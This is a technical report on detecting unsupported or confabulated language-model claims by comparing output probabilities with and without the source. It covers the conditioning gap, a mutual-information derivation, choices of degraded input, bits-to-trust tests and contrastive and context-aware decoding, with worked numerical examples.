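# Comparing a model's output probabilities with and without its source to detect unsupported claims

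## Grounded and confabulated output, and how a model's probabilities are compared

Comparing a language model's output probabilities with and without its source is a way to check whether an answer is based on that source. The model scores the same words twice, once with the document, image or other input in place (the full condition) and once with that input removed, replaced or damaged (the degraded condition). Words that become much less probable in the degraded condition probably depended at least partly on the source. Words whose probabilities barely change may have come from patterns in the training data, and the claim they make may have no basis in the source.

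The check is useful because readers can't tell where a fluent sentence came from just by reading it. In its 2024 profile of generative AI risks, NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of a summary of patient records whose invented content could lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis.

### Scoring an answer that already exists

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a raw number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The system picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process, without checking facts at any step. NIST therefore treats invented content as a natural result of the design, since text that follows the statistics of the training data is only sometimes accurate.

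The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. These products quickly become too small to work with easily (ten tokens at 0.5 each give less than 0.001), so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. A token's log-probability is zero if its probability is 1, and becomes more negative as the token becomes less likely. The unit is the nat when natural logarithms are used. Longer answers have more negative terms, so most scores divide the sum by the number of tokens.

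A model can score a finished answer without generating it again. It receives the complete text and computes the probability it would have given each token, based on the tokens before it. This is called teacher forcing, a term from neural network training, where the network receives the correct previous word at each step regardless of what it predicted. Because the whole text is already available, the model can score it in one pass, while generation has to go token by token. *Deterministic Hallucination Detection in Medical VQA via Confidence-Evidence Bayesian Gain* (Asadi, Nedaee and colleagues, 2026) applies the technique to questions about medical images. The method generates one answer, then scores it once with the image and once without. Two rival methods in the paper's comparison generated 10 and 20 answers per question and needed a second model to sort them by meaning. Teacher-forced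 scoring also involves no random sampling, so a given answer always gets the same score.

The model that computes the probabilities (the scorer) can be different from the one that wrote the answer (the generator). In *ConSens*, Vankov, Ivanov and colleagues (2025) scored text from ChatGPT and GPT-4o with Llama 3.2 1B, a model small enough for a phone. Using a separate scorer helps when a company sells access to a generator but keeps its probabilities private. However, the results then describe how the source affects the scorer, and the generator may have used the source differently, as Bouke (2026) warns in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*.

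### Passages and images as sources

In text systems the source often arrives through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search component finds passages that look relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt, and the model writes its answer from them, often with a citation after each sentence. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) used a typical setup. They gave the model five passages of roughly 100 tokens each and told it to use only those passages, cite exactly one per sentence, and reply "I don't know" if the passages were insufficient. The question doesn't count as part of the source and stays in the prompt in both conditions. Removing the source therefore shows what the model would say from the question and its training alone, which is called the language prior.

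An image can be a source in the same way, and here the language prior is strong. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from visual questions in 20 categories. Leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, still confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. On six standard benchmarks, four such models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy without the images. *Mirage* also suggests in passing that this comparison can show that a system is not basing its outputs on the image, if they barely change when the image is removed.

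### Dependence, support and truth

Three questions about an answer are easy to confuse: whether it depends on the source, so that changing the source would change its probability; whether the source supports it, by stating or implying it; and whether it is true.

If a model is asked for the capital of Germany and given a document that names Berlin, the answer "Berlin" is true and the document supports it. But the model may have produced the answer from training and attached the citation afterwards, and the printed answer would look the same. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), who give this example in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization and estimate that up to 57% of the citations in their experiment were of this kind.

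In a controlled version of the experiment, Khan and Bhuyan copied four words from a model's own sentence into a passage the model had not cited, then asked the question again. In one case, the model had named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. After they pasted "Heath Ledger plays the" into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, the citation moved to the passage with the copied words for 9–15% of claims on three Wikipedia-based question sets and about 3% on a set drawn from the web. Matching words can therefore change which passage a model cites, but the test doesn't show where the answer itself came from.

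A source can also support a falsehood. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, told Qwen2.5-7B that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 US presidential election and asked who the president was. The model named Oliver Trump, with higher logits than it gave to "Joe Biden" when it had no context. The answer is false, but it depends on the source and the source supports it, so comparing probabilities with and without the source will not catch the error. Arguably it should not, because a RAG system is meant to answer from its passages, as Bouke points out, and errors in the passages are a separate problem.

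Claims that are true but unsupported cause trouble mostly in benchmarks. Suppose a reference answer gives only a novelist's name, and the model adds the correct year of birth. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) defines two criteria that give different results for this answer. Under reference faithfulness, an answer fails if it contains any claim that the reference does not support, so the birth year makes this one fail. Under factual correctness, an answer fails only if a claim contradicts the reference or is a specific falsehood, so this one passes. Of 300 answers from the model Mistral-7B, GPT-5.4 with a faithfulness-style prompt marked 144 as hallucinated that a human annotator had judged factually correct. With a prompt that asked about factual correctness, it marked 40 such answers as hallucinated.

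Claims that depend on the source but aren't supported by it are difficult for a detector. Bouke notes that an invented sentence can become more probable when the model is given a passage on the same topic. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) includes an example that fits this pattern. A paragraph places the origin of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but a model's summary places it in the "mountain ranges of central Africa". The paragraph contradicts this claim, but much of the summary's wording comes from the paragraph, so a scorer would probably find the whole sentence far more likely with the paragraph than without it.

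The word "confabulation" has a broad and a narrow sense. NIST applies it to any false content that a system presents confidently, and also to output that diverges from the input. Zhou and colleagues use it about as broadly. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, limit it to answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, in that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may name the right mutation of the KRAS protein in one sample and a wrong one in the next. Their method, semantic entropy, samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, so it is suited to detecting arbitrary errors but misses a mistake that the model repeats every time. The narrow sense is still in use, for instance in *Soft-Community Kernel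 Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026).

In this report, "confabulated output" has a broad meaning that covers any fluent claim presented as based on the source or on knowledge when it is based on neither. An invented detail counts even if the model repeats it in every sample. A claim is grounded if the source supports it.

### The conditioning gap

The basic measure of dependence is the conditioning gap, the mean log-probability per token in the full condition minus the mean in the degraded condition. For an answer or sentence *y* of *n* tokens, a question *q*, a source *s* and a degraded source *s′*:

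$$\text{gap}(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, q, s) - \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, q, s')\right]$$

Here *y*<sub>t</sub> is the token at position *t*, and *y*<sub><t</sub> are the tokens before it. Bouke uses this formula with an empty *s′*, and other choices of *s′* give different results. When *s′* is empty, the sum without the division by *n* is the conditional pointwise mutual information between the answer and the source.

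Suppose a document gives 1987 as the year a firm opened, and the answer repeats the year. The token "1987" has probability 0.80 with the document and 0.02 without it, so the gap is ln(0.80/0.02), or 3.69 nats. Suppose the answer also includes a phrase about the founder's motives, which aren't in the document. Each token of the phrase has probability 0.30 with the document and 0.25 without it, so the gap for each token is ln(0.30/0.25), or 0.18 nats.

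High confidence alone would not distinguish these cases from "Berlin". The model gives "Berlin" a probability of 0.99 with the document and 0.97 without it, a gap of only 0.02, although the document supports it. Judged by this gap, "Berlin" looks less supported than the invented phrase.

Averaging can also make supported and unsupported text indistinguishable. If "1987" sits in a sentence of 20 tokens and the probabilities of the other 19 do not change, the average gap for the sentence is 3.69/20, or 0.18, the same as for the unsupported phrase. Vankov and colleagues deal with this by leaving out function words such as "the" and "and", along with words that already appear in the question. Bouke scores each sentence separately so that the average of a long answer does not hide one unsupported sentence.

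Vankov and colleagues give an example with the question "What is David Baker known for?" and a fixed answer that calls him a biochemist and computational biologist. They report the measured perplexity of each word, which for a single token is one divided by its probability. The last column below comes from taking logarithms of their figures.

| Source shown to the scorer | "biochemist" | "computational" | "biologist" | Gap (nats per word) |
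|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,814 | 7,117 | 1.61 | – |
| Baker is an American scientist who designs proteins | 264 | 294 | 1.72 | 2.01 |
| A grammatical but meaningless sentence | 3,099 | 14,517 | 2.01 | −0.16 |
| Baker is an English professional footballer | 234,191 | 61,734 | 1.63 | −2.02 |

The relevant source makes the word "biochemist" about 18 times more probable, even though the word does not appear in it. The probability of "biologist" hardly changes in any row, because "computational" already makes it easy to predict. The gap can also be negative, as with the footballer sentence, which makes the answer less likely than it is with no source.

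### Raising an alarm and steering generation

To test whether low gaps identify unsupported claims, researchers take a set of claims with known labels and compute the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that the detector ranks a random unsupported claim as more suspicious than a random supported one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if two unsupported claims have gaps of 0.2 and 0.6, and three supported claims have gaps of 3.1, 1.2 and 0.1, there are six pairs of one unsupported and one supported claim. The unsupported claim has the lower gap in four of them, so the AUC is 4/6, or 0.67.

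The AUC doesn't depend on a threshold or on the share of unsupported claims, so it is useful for comparing methods. A working system still needs a threshold, and because most of the claims it checks will be grounded, false alarms can outnumber correct detections even when the AUC is good. The AUC also depends on what the labels measure, so the same detector can score differently when claims are labeled for support than when they are labeled for truth.

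A detector of this kind scores the answer after the model has generated it, without changing it, and flags claims whose probabilities differ little with and without the source, so that a person or a stronger checker can review them. The same comparison can also be used to steer the model as it generates the answer. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) describes a case where LLaMA is given a document listing Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but still answers "Two" when asked how many the country has won. The paper's method, context-aware decoding, computes the probabilities for each next token with and without the document, then shifts the choice toward tokens that the document makes more probable.

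Steering compares candidates for a single position, so only their movement relative to each other matters, but it needs the generator's full distribution at every step. An alarm needs only the probabilities of the tokens in the text, which any scorer can supply. But it has to compare one sentence's gap with another's, and dates, names and stock phrases behave very differently. A contrast that steers well may therefore make a poor alarm. Bouke recommends using the alarm to decide which sentences a reviewer should read first, and advises against letting it block text without human review.

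## What the contrast measures, and how the choice of degraded input changes it

In information theory, the conditioning gap, summed over an answer instead of averaged, measures how strongly the answer and the source are associated for a given question. This interpretation holds only under a condition that real models don't quite meet. The gap also depends on what the scorer is given in place of the source. An empty prompt, an unrelated document and a blurred photograph can all give different gaps for the same sentence.

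### The summed gap as mutual information

Asadi and colleagues give the derivation in their paper on medical images, whose method has the name Confidence-Evidence Bayesian Gain, or CEBaG. Let *G* be the summed gap when the degraded condition has no source at all:

$$G = \log P(y \mid q, s) - \log P(y \mid q)$$

Bayes' rule rewrites the first probability:

$$P(y \mid q, s) = \frac{P(s \mid y, q)\,P(y \mid q)}{P(s \mid q)}$$

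After substitution, the two copies of log *P*(*y* | *q*) cancel:

$$G = \log P(s \mid y, q) - \log P(s \mid q) = \log \frac{P(y, s \mid q)}{P(y \mid q)\,P(s \mid q)}$$

The last expression is the pointwise mutual information between the answer and the source, given the question. It is zero if the two are independent, positive if they occur together more often than independence predicts, and negative if less often. Because log *P*(*s* | *q*) does not involve the answer, ranking answers to one question by *G* gives the same order as ranking them by how probable each would make the source.

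A high *G* is therefore evidence that the answer and the source are associated, which is weaker than evidence that the source supports the answer. For example, an answer that mentions a hospital ward makes a medical record more probable as the source, regardless of what the answer claims about the patient.

The derivation also requires all these probabilities to come from one joint distribution, where *P*(*y* | *q*) is the average of *P*(*y* | *q*, *s*) over every source that might accompany the question. A language model instead runs a second pass on a prompt with no source, without computing that average.

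Suppose a question could come with only two documents, each equally often, and the model gives an answer a probability of 0.8 with the first and 0.2 with the second. The average is 0.5, so the mutual information is 0.47 nats with the first document and −0.92 with the second. If the pass without a document gives 0.02, the measured gaps are 3.69 and 2.30, and both documents seem to raise the answer's probability. No joint distribution allows this, because the two probabilities can't both exceed their average.

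*CONTESTS* (2024), which tests whether a model's probabilities agree with each other, has a toy example of the same kind. Separate estimates for a two-word text give the pair a probability of 0.81 when multiplied in one order and 0.01 in the other. Ordinary next-token models avoid this contradiction within a single text. According to *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (2023), this is because a model that reads left to right supplies exactly as many free probabilities as a joint distribution has. But deleting the source creates a different text, in which the answer directly follows the question, and its probabilities need not match the average over sources. Images add a further difficulty because the medical models in the CEBaG paper only write text and assign no probability to an X-ray.

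The choice of sources to average over also matters. *PromptNCE* (2026), a method that estimates mutual information by prompting, treats *P*(*y*) as a property of a particular dataset. Its prompt includes four examples from that dataset, because a model's general estimate of how common an answer is may not match the answer's frequency in the dataset. A hospital's records and the open web would similarly give different averages for the same medical answer.

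Methods differ on whether a large gap counts for or against an answer. Bouke flags sentences with low gaps. CEBaG multiplies the spread of the answer's token log-probabilities by 1 + |*G*|/*n*, so a large shift in either direction makes an answer more suspicious. The reasoning is that the image may have changed the model's predictions a lot without resolving its uncertainty.

### Two formal properties

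Bouke scores each answer with the full source, with no source, and with each of five passages removed in turn. The leave-one-out drop is the largest fall in a sentence's mean log-probability when one passage disappears. The gap and the drop use only the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares the full distributions *P* and *Q* over the vocabulary in two conditions:

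$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from *P* to *M* is the average of log(*P*/*M*) over tokens drawn from *P*. For a one-token answer drawn from the full condition, the expected conditioning gap equals the KL divergence from the full distribution to the degraded one.

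**Proposition 1.** If the scorer's distribution at every token of a sentence is the same in the full condition, in the empty condition and after each single removal, then every score for that sentence is zero.

If the distributions are equal, the token probabilities are equal too, so each difference of logarithms is zero. Each JSD is also zero because it compares a distribution with itself, and the averages and maximums of these zeros are zero. So if a score is nonzero, at least one of the removals must have changed the model's output distribution.

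The proposition requires the whole distributions to be equal because the printed token can keep its probability while the probabilities of other tokens change. If the printed token is "1987" and a document leaves its probability at 0.3 but moves the other 0.7 from "1986" to "1990", the gap for "1987" is zero but the JSD is 0.7 ln 2, or about 0.49 nats.

**Proposition 2.** Every JSD score lies between 0 and ln 2, which is 0.69 nats or one bit.

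Bouke's proof uses a fair coin to decide whether to draw a token from *P* or from *Q*. The JSD is the information the token gives about the coin toss, which is at most one bit, or ln 2 nats. A direct proof also works. KL is never negative, which gives the lower bound of zero. *M* is at least half of *P* at every token, so *P*/*M* is at most 2 and the average of its logarithm is at most ln 2. The same is true for *Q*. The conditioning gap has no upper bound, because a token's probability without the source can be arbitrarily close to zero.

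Neither proposition involves support, so neither implies anything about how well a detector works. Both would hold for a scorer that gave every supported sentence a gap of 0 and every invented one a gap of 3 nats, yet a detector that treats low gaps as suspicious would then have an AUC of 0. A detector works only if unsupported sentences mostly come from the language prior and supported ones mostly change in probability when the source is removed, which only experiments can establish. Bouke makes the same reservation about accuracy, and in the experiments the JSD scores, despite being bounded, ranked sentences less well than perplexity.

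### Supported claims with low gaps and unsupported claims with high ones

Constructed cases show how each of those two facts can fail. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

The small gap for "Berlin" in the earlier example depended on what the scorer had learned in training, so the same claim can have very different gaps with different scorers. Suppose a press release names a company's new chief executive and a summary repeats the name. A scorer trained before the announcement gives the surname a probability of 0.90 with the release and 0.0001 without it, a gap of 9.1 nats. A scorer trained afterwards gives 0.95 and 0.85, a gap of 0.11 nats, even though the release supports the summary equally well in both cases.

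The leave-one-out drop fails to detect support that is duplicated across passages. Suppose two passages both state that a bridge opened in 1932. The year has probability 0.90 with both passages, 0.88 with either one alone, and 0.03 with neither. Removing one passage lowers the log-probability by only 0.02, so the year looks unsupported, even though removing both lowers it by 3.40.

Support that is spread across passages causes a milder version of the problem. Suppose a 20-token sentence takes four facts from four passages, and removing a passage lowers the log-probability of its fact by 3 nats. Removing any one passage then gives an average drop of 0.15 nats per token, while removing all the context gives a drop of 0.60. Bouke therefore uses an empty context to detect support that is spread out, and recommends dividing the source into chunks that match its units of evidence.

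An invented detail can have a high gap because it fits the topic. Suppose a record describes a patient with chest pain and doesn't mention medication, but a summary adds that the patient received aspirin. "Aspirin" might have probability 0.40 with the record and 0.01 without it. The gap is 3.69 nats, the same as for the correctly copied year "1987" in the earlier example. This gap correctly reflects mutual information, since aspirin and chest pain are associated.

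*The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) put different sentences before "The capital of Germany is" and measured the change in the logit of "Berlin". "Germany's capital city is Berlin" raised it by 4.8, and "The capital of France is Paris" raised it by 1.8 despite containing no information about Germany. The sentence about France works as an example of the task, and the model then answers more readily.

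An answer's earlier words can also make its later ones predictable without the source. Suppose a summary correctly names the surgeon, Okafor, in its first sentence and again in its third. The first mention has probability 0.70 with the source and 0.0001 without it, a gap of 8.9 nats. By the third sentence, the name has already appeared in the answer in both conditions, and the probabilities are 0.95 with the source and 0.90 without it, a gap of 0.05 nats. With teacher forcing, a sentence's gap measures only what the source adds beyond the question and the answer so far, so a detector that scores sentences separately measures nearly all of the source's effect on a repeated fact at its first mention.

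### Ways to degrade the source

Any change to the source also changes something else about the prompt or the model, and the gap includes the effect of both.

| Degraded input | What it keeps | What else it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Empty context | The question | Shortens the prompt, moves the answer to earlier positions and can break the layout; an instruction to use "the passages below" now invites "I don't know" |
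| Random documents | Approximate length and layout | Adds new topics, names and numbers |
| Redacted spans | Labels, layout and the rest of the source | Marks the evidence as missing, which encourages abstention |
| Distorted image | Length, position and format | May leave most of the content recognisable |
| No image | The question | Shortens the prompt; the model may abstain, guess or describe an imagined picture |
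| Masked attention heads | The whole prompt | Can disable abilities unrelated to the source |

**Length and position.** *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) measured how extra text affects a model's ability to retrieve a fact from its prompt. Each prompt contained one fact, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and Liu scored the correct code with different material around it. With Qwen2.5-1.5B and 32,000 tokens, filler made of random numbers lowered the correct code's log-probability by 0.004 nats compared with the fact alone. The drop was 1.20 nats when Liu hid the same filler from the model's attention but kept the position numbers. It was 4.76 nats when the added text was statements in the same format as the fact, some of which gave the river a different code.

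Length alone therefore did almost no harm in that task, though a different small model, OLMo-2-1B, lost 0.57 nats when neutral filler was added, at only 2,048 tokens. Longer inputs may harm reasoning more. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that performance on mathematics, question answering and coding fell by 13.9% to 85% as inputs grew, even when the models could retrieve everything relevant. Performance still fell when the added tokens were whitespace or were hidden from attention.

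Liu disputes that hidden tokens isolate the effect of length, because they leave long gaps in the position numbering that don't occur in training. Whitespace can also hurt performance. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects, 4,096 tokens of whitespace cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%, while neutral text cut it only to 57.5%. Neutral visible text therefore looks like the safer filler for keeping a degraded prompt the same length.

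**Random documents.** *LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) replaces the retrieved documents with ones retrieved for another question. It compares the two next-token distributions using maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that accounts for similarity between tokens, so a shift from "doctor" to "physician" counts for less than a shift from "doctor" to "bridge". Like the JSD, this distance has no sign, so it doesn't show whether the real documents made the generated word more or less likely.

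Yeh and colleagues also checked whether the distance measures how much a model uses the documents. On all four models they tried, it was larger for answers written with documents than for those written without, and larger for summaries than for answers to questions. This is good evidence that the distance tracks how much an answer depends on the documents, but the checks did not test whether the documents support the answer. The choice of random documents had little effect on detection performance, which had a standard deviation of less than 0.0025 across five choices.

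Despite that stability, random documents can themselves shift the model's output. In the example from Kukreja and colleagues, the irrelevant sentence "Computers are useful" lowered the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1, and a longer sentence about computers lowered it by 2.3. The false statement "The capital of Germany is Munich" lowered it only slightly more, by 2.6, while the single word "Calculator" lowered it by 0.2. Replacing a useful document with an irrelevant one can therefore both remove support and add interference, which makes the gap wider than it would be against an empty prompt.

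The gap also depends on how similar the random documents are to the source. If the replacement for the chest-pain record is another cardiology record, "aspirin" might keep a probability of 0.30, and its gap would shrink from 3.69 to 0.29 nats. Such a replacement cancels the effect of the topic, as a detector of invented details requires. But another patient's record also introduces that patient's dates and doses, and Liu's results show how strongly conflicting values in a familiar format can influence a model. Yeh and colleagues suggest drawing replacements from the system's own document store or using passages that the search component ranked as less relevant. Either choice would partly cancel the effect of the topic and introduce some conflicting values.

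The CEBaG paper compares two ways to degrade a medical image. The first is to rotate, crop and blur it, as an earlier detector called Vision-Amplified Semantic Entropy (VASE) does, and the second is to remove it. To remove it for the MedGemma models, Asadi and colleagues sent a message with no image or pixel data. For the other two models, they also deleted the marker that shows where an image belongs in the prompt. They then calculated how closely the log-probabilities in each degraded condition correlated with those for the real image.

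| Model | Correlation after removing the image | Correlation after distorting it |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4b-it | 0.777 | 0.938 |
| LLaVA-Med-v1.5-Mistral-7B | 0.957 | 0.999 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 0.974 | 0.995 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4b-it | 0.975 | 0.998 |

For every model, removing the image changed the pattern of log-probabilities more than distorting it did. Asadi and colleagues conclude that a distorted image poorly approximates having no information from the image, and that this explains why their method outperforms VASE. The first conclusion is plausible, because a rotated and slightly blurred X-ray still shows a good deal. The comparison doesn't establish the second, because VASE also differs from their method in sampling 20 answers and grouping them by meaning.

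The correlations are also a poor measure of the size of the gaps. If removing the image lowered every log-probability by 2 nats, the correlation would still be 1. The correlation over a whole test set could also be 0.999 even if, for a few answers, the blur erased the one small lesion that mattered.

A model may still behave as if it had an image after the image is removed. In *Mirage*, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose medical images that they had not supplied, 200 times for each of five kinds of image. The invented findings were biased toward disease, and common diagnoses included heart attacks and melanoma. If a scorer has the same bias, it will give "melanoma" a high probability even without an image, so a correct diagnosis of melanoma would have a misleadingly small gap.

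The wording of the prompt also matters. In *Mirage*, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell on all three benchmarks when the prompt said the image was missing and asked the model to guess. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions with images, silently omitting the image gave better results than asking for a guess in 23 of 30 subjects and worse results in 5. These results are accuracies, not log-probabilities, but they suggest that "no image" covers at least two different language priors. A tester has to choose between them when writing the degraded prompt.

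**Masked attention heads.** Attention heads are the parts of a model that carry information from earlier positions to later ones. Switching some of them off can weaken the source's influence without changing the prompt, but it is hard to find heads that do only this. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), disabling five chosen heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance by about 41% on school mathematics problems and about 60% on arithmetic, but only 1% on general tasks. Disabling five random heads did little damage on most tasks. A mask can therefore destroy a specific skill, and a sentence that needs that skill would then seem to depend on the source even if it doesn't.

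Masking can also leave the source's influence in place. When Kukreja and colleagues stopped the heads in a model's middle layers from reading an irrelevant passage at the point where the answer begins, the logit of the correct answer recovered by at most 0.17. Replacing those heads' outputs with outputs from a run without the passage reversed 41–90% of the drop in the logit, so the passage had evidently still affected the heads indirectly. The same replacement removed 45–87% of the benefit of a helpful passage. A narrower mask on about ten heads recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to irrelevant text, so it reduces distraction reasonably well, but it is a poor substitute for removing the source because it mostly preserved the benefit of useful text.

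### Pseudo-priors and bits-to-trust

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) specifies a degraded input that omits only the evidence for one claim and keeps the template, the question, the possible answers and any competing cues. The probability of the correct answer given this input is its pseudo-prior, which differs from the language prior because the rest of the prompt is still there. For example, if a prompt assigns a variable three values in turn and asks for the first, deleting the first value leaves the later ones to mislead the model, and the pseudo-prior may be well below chance.

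In practice, Karim and colleagues replace the evidence with "[REDACTED]". They acknowledge that this is not neutral, since it shows that something is missing and makes the model more likely to abstain. They therefore propose a family of null inputs, in which the evidence is redacted, deleted, or masked with text of the same length. Their reading comprehension tests add a fourth input with no evidence at all. A claim passes only if it passes with every null input, a rule they call envelope certification.

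They then ask how far the evidence has to move the model. Let the pseudo-prior of the correct answer be *p*₀ and its desired probability be *p*. Their theorem gives a lower bound on the divergence between the full-condition distribution *P* and the degraded one *Q*:

$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) \;\ge\; \text{KL}(\text{Ber}(p) \,\|\, \text{Ber}(p_0)) = p \ln\frac{p}{p_0} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}$$

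Ber(*p*) is a yes-or-no distribution with probability *p* of yes. The bound holds because sorting all outcomes into "correct" and "not correct" discards detail, which can't make two distributions easier to tell apart. The right-hand side is the "bits-to-trust", a name from the earlier paper *Predictable Compression Failures* (Chlon, Karim and Awada, 2025).

For a pseudo-prior of 0.05 and a target of 0.9, Karim and colleagues print a cost of 2.25 nats, or 3.2 bits. The formula gives a slightly higher figure:

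$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.05} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.95} = 2.601 - 0.225 = 2.38 \text{ nats} = 3.43 \text{ bits}$$

The contrast measures only how far the source moves the model's prediction, and a false document, such as the one that named Oliver Trump, can move it as far as a true one.

To turn the bound into a test, Karim and colleagues let *p*₁ be the probability that a verifier model gives a claim in the full condition and *τ* the required probability, usually 0.75. A claim passes if

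$$\text{KL}(\text{Ber}(p_1) \,\|\, \text{Ber}(p_0)) \ge \text{KL}(\text{Ber}(\tau) \,\|\, \text{Ber}(p_0))$$

They argue that redaction errs on the safe side, because it lowers *p*₀, which raises the required number of bits and so flags more claims. But a lower *p*₀ also raises the number of bits measured for the claim. The divergence of Ber(*p*) from Ber(*p*₀) increases as *p* rises above *p*₀. So if *p*₁ and *τ* are both above *p*₀, the claim passes exactly when *p*₁ is at least *τ*. For any *τ* between 0.30 and 0.80, a claim with *p*₁ = 0.80 passes whether *p*₀ is 0.30 or 0.05. In these cases the test is an ordinary confidence threshold, and the degraded run doesn't affect the verdict.

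This probably explains a result that Karim and colleagues present as robustness. In an audit of simple lookup tasks, no verdict changed with the null input, even though average pseudo-priors ranged from about 0.10 to 0.36 depending on the null input and the distance to the evidence. All those averages are well below 0.75.

The choice of null input can matter only when *p*₀ is not below both of the other probabilities, and in those cases the test can give the wrong result. A well-known fact with *p*₀ = 0.90 and *p*₁ = 0.95 fails because the divergence is only 0.02 nats and the test requires 0.09. A claim that the source contradicts, with *p*₀ = 0.50 and *p*₁ = 0.05, passes because the divergence is 0.49 nats, above the required 0.13, and does not show whether the probability rose or fell. Also requiring *p*₁ to exceed *p*₀ would fix the second case. On a reading-comprehension benchmark where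 the choice did matter, 22.8% of answers passed with no evidence as the null input, 26.0% with same-length masking, 27.4% with redaction and 29.3% with deletion. Only 21.1% passed with all four.

The full condition also varies, because a model's probabilities depend on the order of the passages. Chlon and colleagues tested 16 orders on each of 3,059 items and found that the spread in probabilities grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of passages. Their test uses the lowest probability across orders to set the bits-to-trust, then lets the system answer only if the average information across orders reaches that amount. Their guarantee covers yes-or-no judgments and needs a reference from outside the model, such as a database lookup or a calibrated verifier. Passage order also affects the leave-one-out drop. Removing the second of five passages moves the last three up a place, and part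 of the measured drop may come from that move.

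## Decoding methods that use the contrast to choose words

*Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first contrastive decoding method, which compared a large language model with a small one and did not involve a source. Later methods replaced the small model with the large model in a degraded condition, and they differ mainly in what they remove or damage.

### A strong model and a weak one

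Li and colleagues tried to improve open-ended writing, such as continuing a news article from its first 32 words. Searching for the most probable text often produces short, repetitive passages, and random sampling often drifts off topic. Small models have these faults more often than large ones, so the method tries to remove them by scoring each candidate token by its log-probability under a large model (such as OPT-13B, with 13 billion parameters) minus its log-probability under a small one (OPT-125M). In one example, the large model gives the correct next word, "1961", a probability of only 0.1 and gives much of the rest to "Hawaii" and "Honolulu", which would repeat earlier words. Subtracting the small model's log-probabilities strongly favors "1961".

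Choosing tokens only by the difference in log probability can fail in two ways. A nonsensical token can score high, as "NetMessage" does in that passage. Its probability is about 3 × 10⁻⁹ under the large model and 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ under the small one, but the difference is 10.6 nats, higher than for "1961". The method can also reject a correct token when both models give it a high probability. The models split "unicorn" into "unic" and "orn", and after "unic" both give "orn" a probability close to 0.99, so the difference is almost zero and many bad continuations score higher.

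Li and colleagues solve both problems with a plausibility constraint, which keeps a token only if its probability under the large model is at least a fixed fraction β of the top token's probability:

$$p_{\text{full}}(y) \ge \beta \max_w p_{\text{full}}(w)$$

They set β to 0.1, which removes any token less than a tenth as probable as the top one. This eliminates "NetMessage", and after "unic" it leaves only "orn", which is then chosen whatever its difference is. When the top probability exceeds 1/1.1, or about 0.91, no other token can meet the cutoff, so the contrast has no effect. This prevents the contrast from overriding easy words, but also from overriding an invented word if the model gives it a high enough probability.

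In human evaluations, judges preferred the method's text for coherence 2.6 times as often as text from nucleus sampling, which samples randomly but excludes unlikely tokens. These evaluations didn't measure faithfulness to a source, but the paper also describes a variant more relevant to faithfulness. It uses the same model in both roles and gives the weak copy only the end of the prompt, so the method maximizes the pointwise mutual information between the generated text and the rest of the prompt.

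### Context-aware decoding

In context-aware decoding (CAD), Shi and colleagues subtract the model's distribution without the document to remove the language prior. With strength α, the new distribution is

$$p_{\text{CAD}}(y_t) = \text{softmax}\left[(1+\alpha)\,\text{logit}(y_t \mid q, s, y_{<t}) - \alpha\,\text{logit}(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})\right]$$

This is the same as multiplying each token's full-condition probability by (*p*<sub>full</sub>/*p*<sub>degraded</sub>)<sup>α</sup> and rescaling the results to sum to 1. At α = 0 the method is ordinary decoding. The table shows one step at α = 0.5, with invented probabilities.

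| Candidate | With the source | Without it | Score before rescaling | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (in the source) | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 × √4 = 0.80 | 0.62 |
| B (from memory) | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 × √0.625 = 0.40 | 0.31 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 × √1 = 0.10 | 0.08 |

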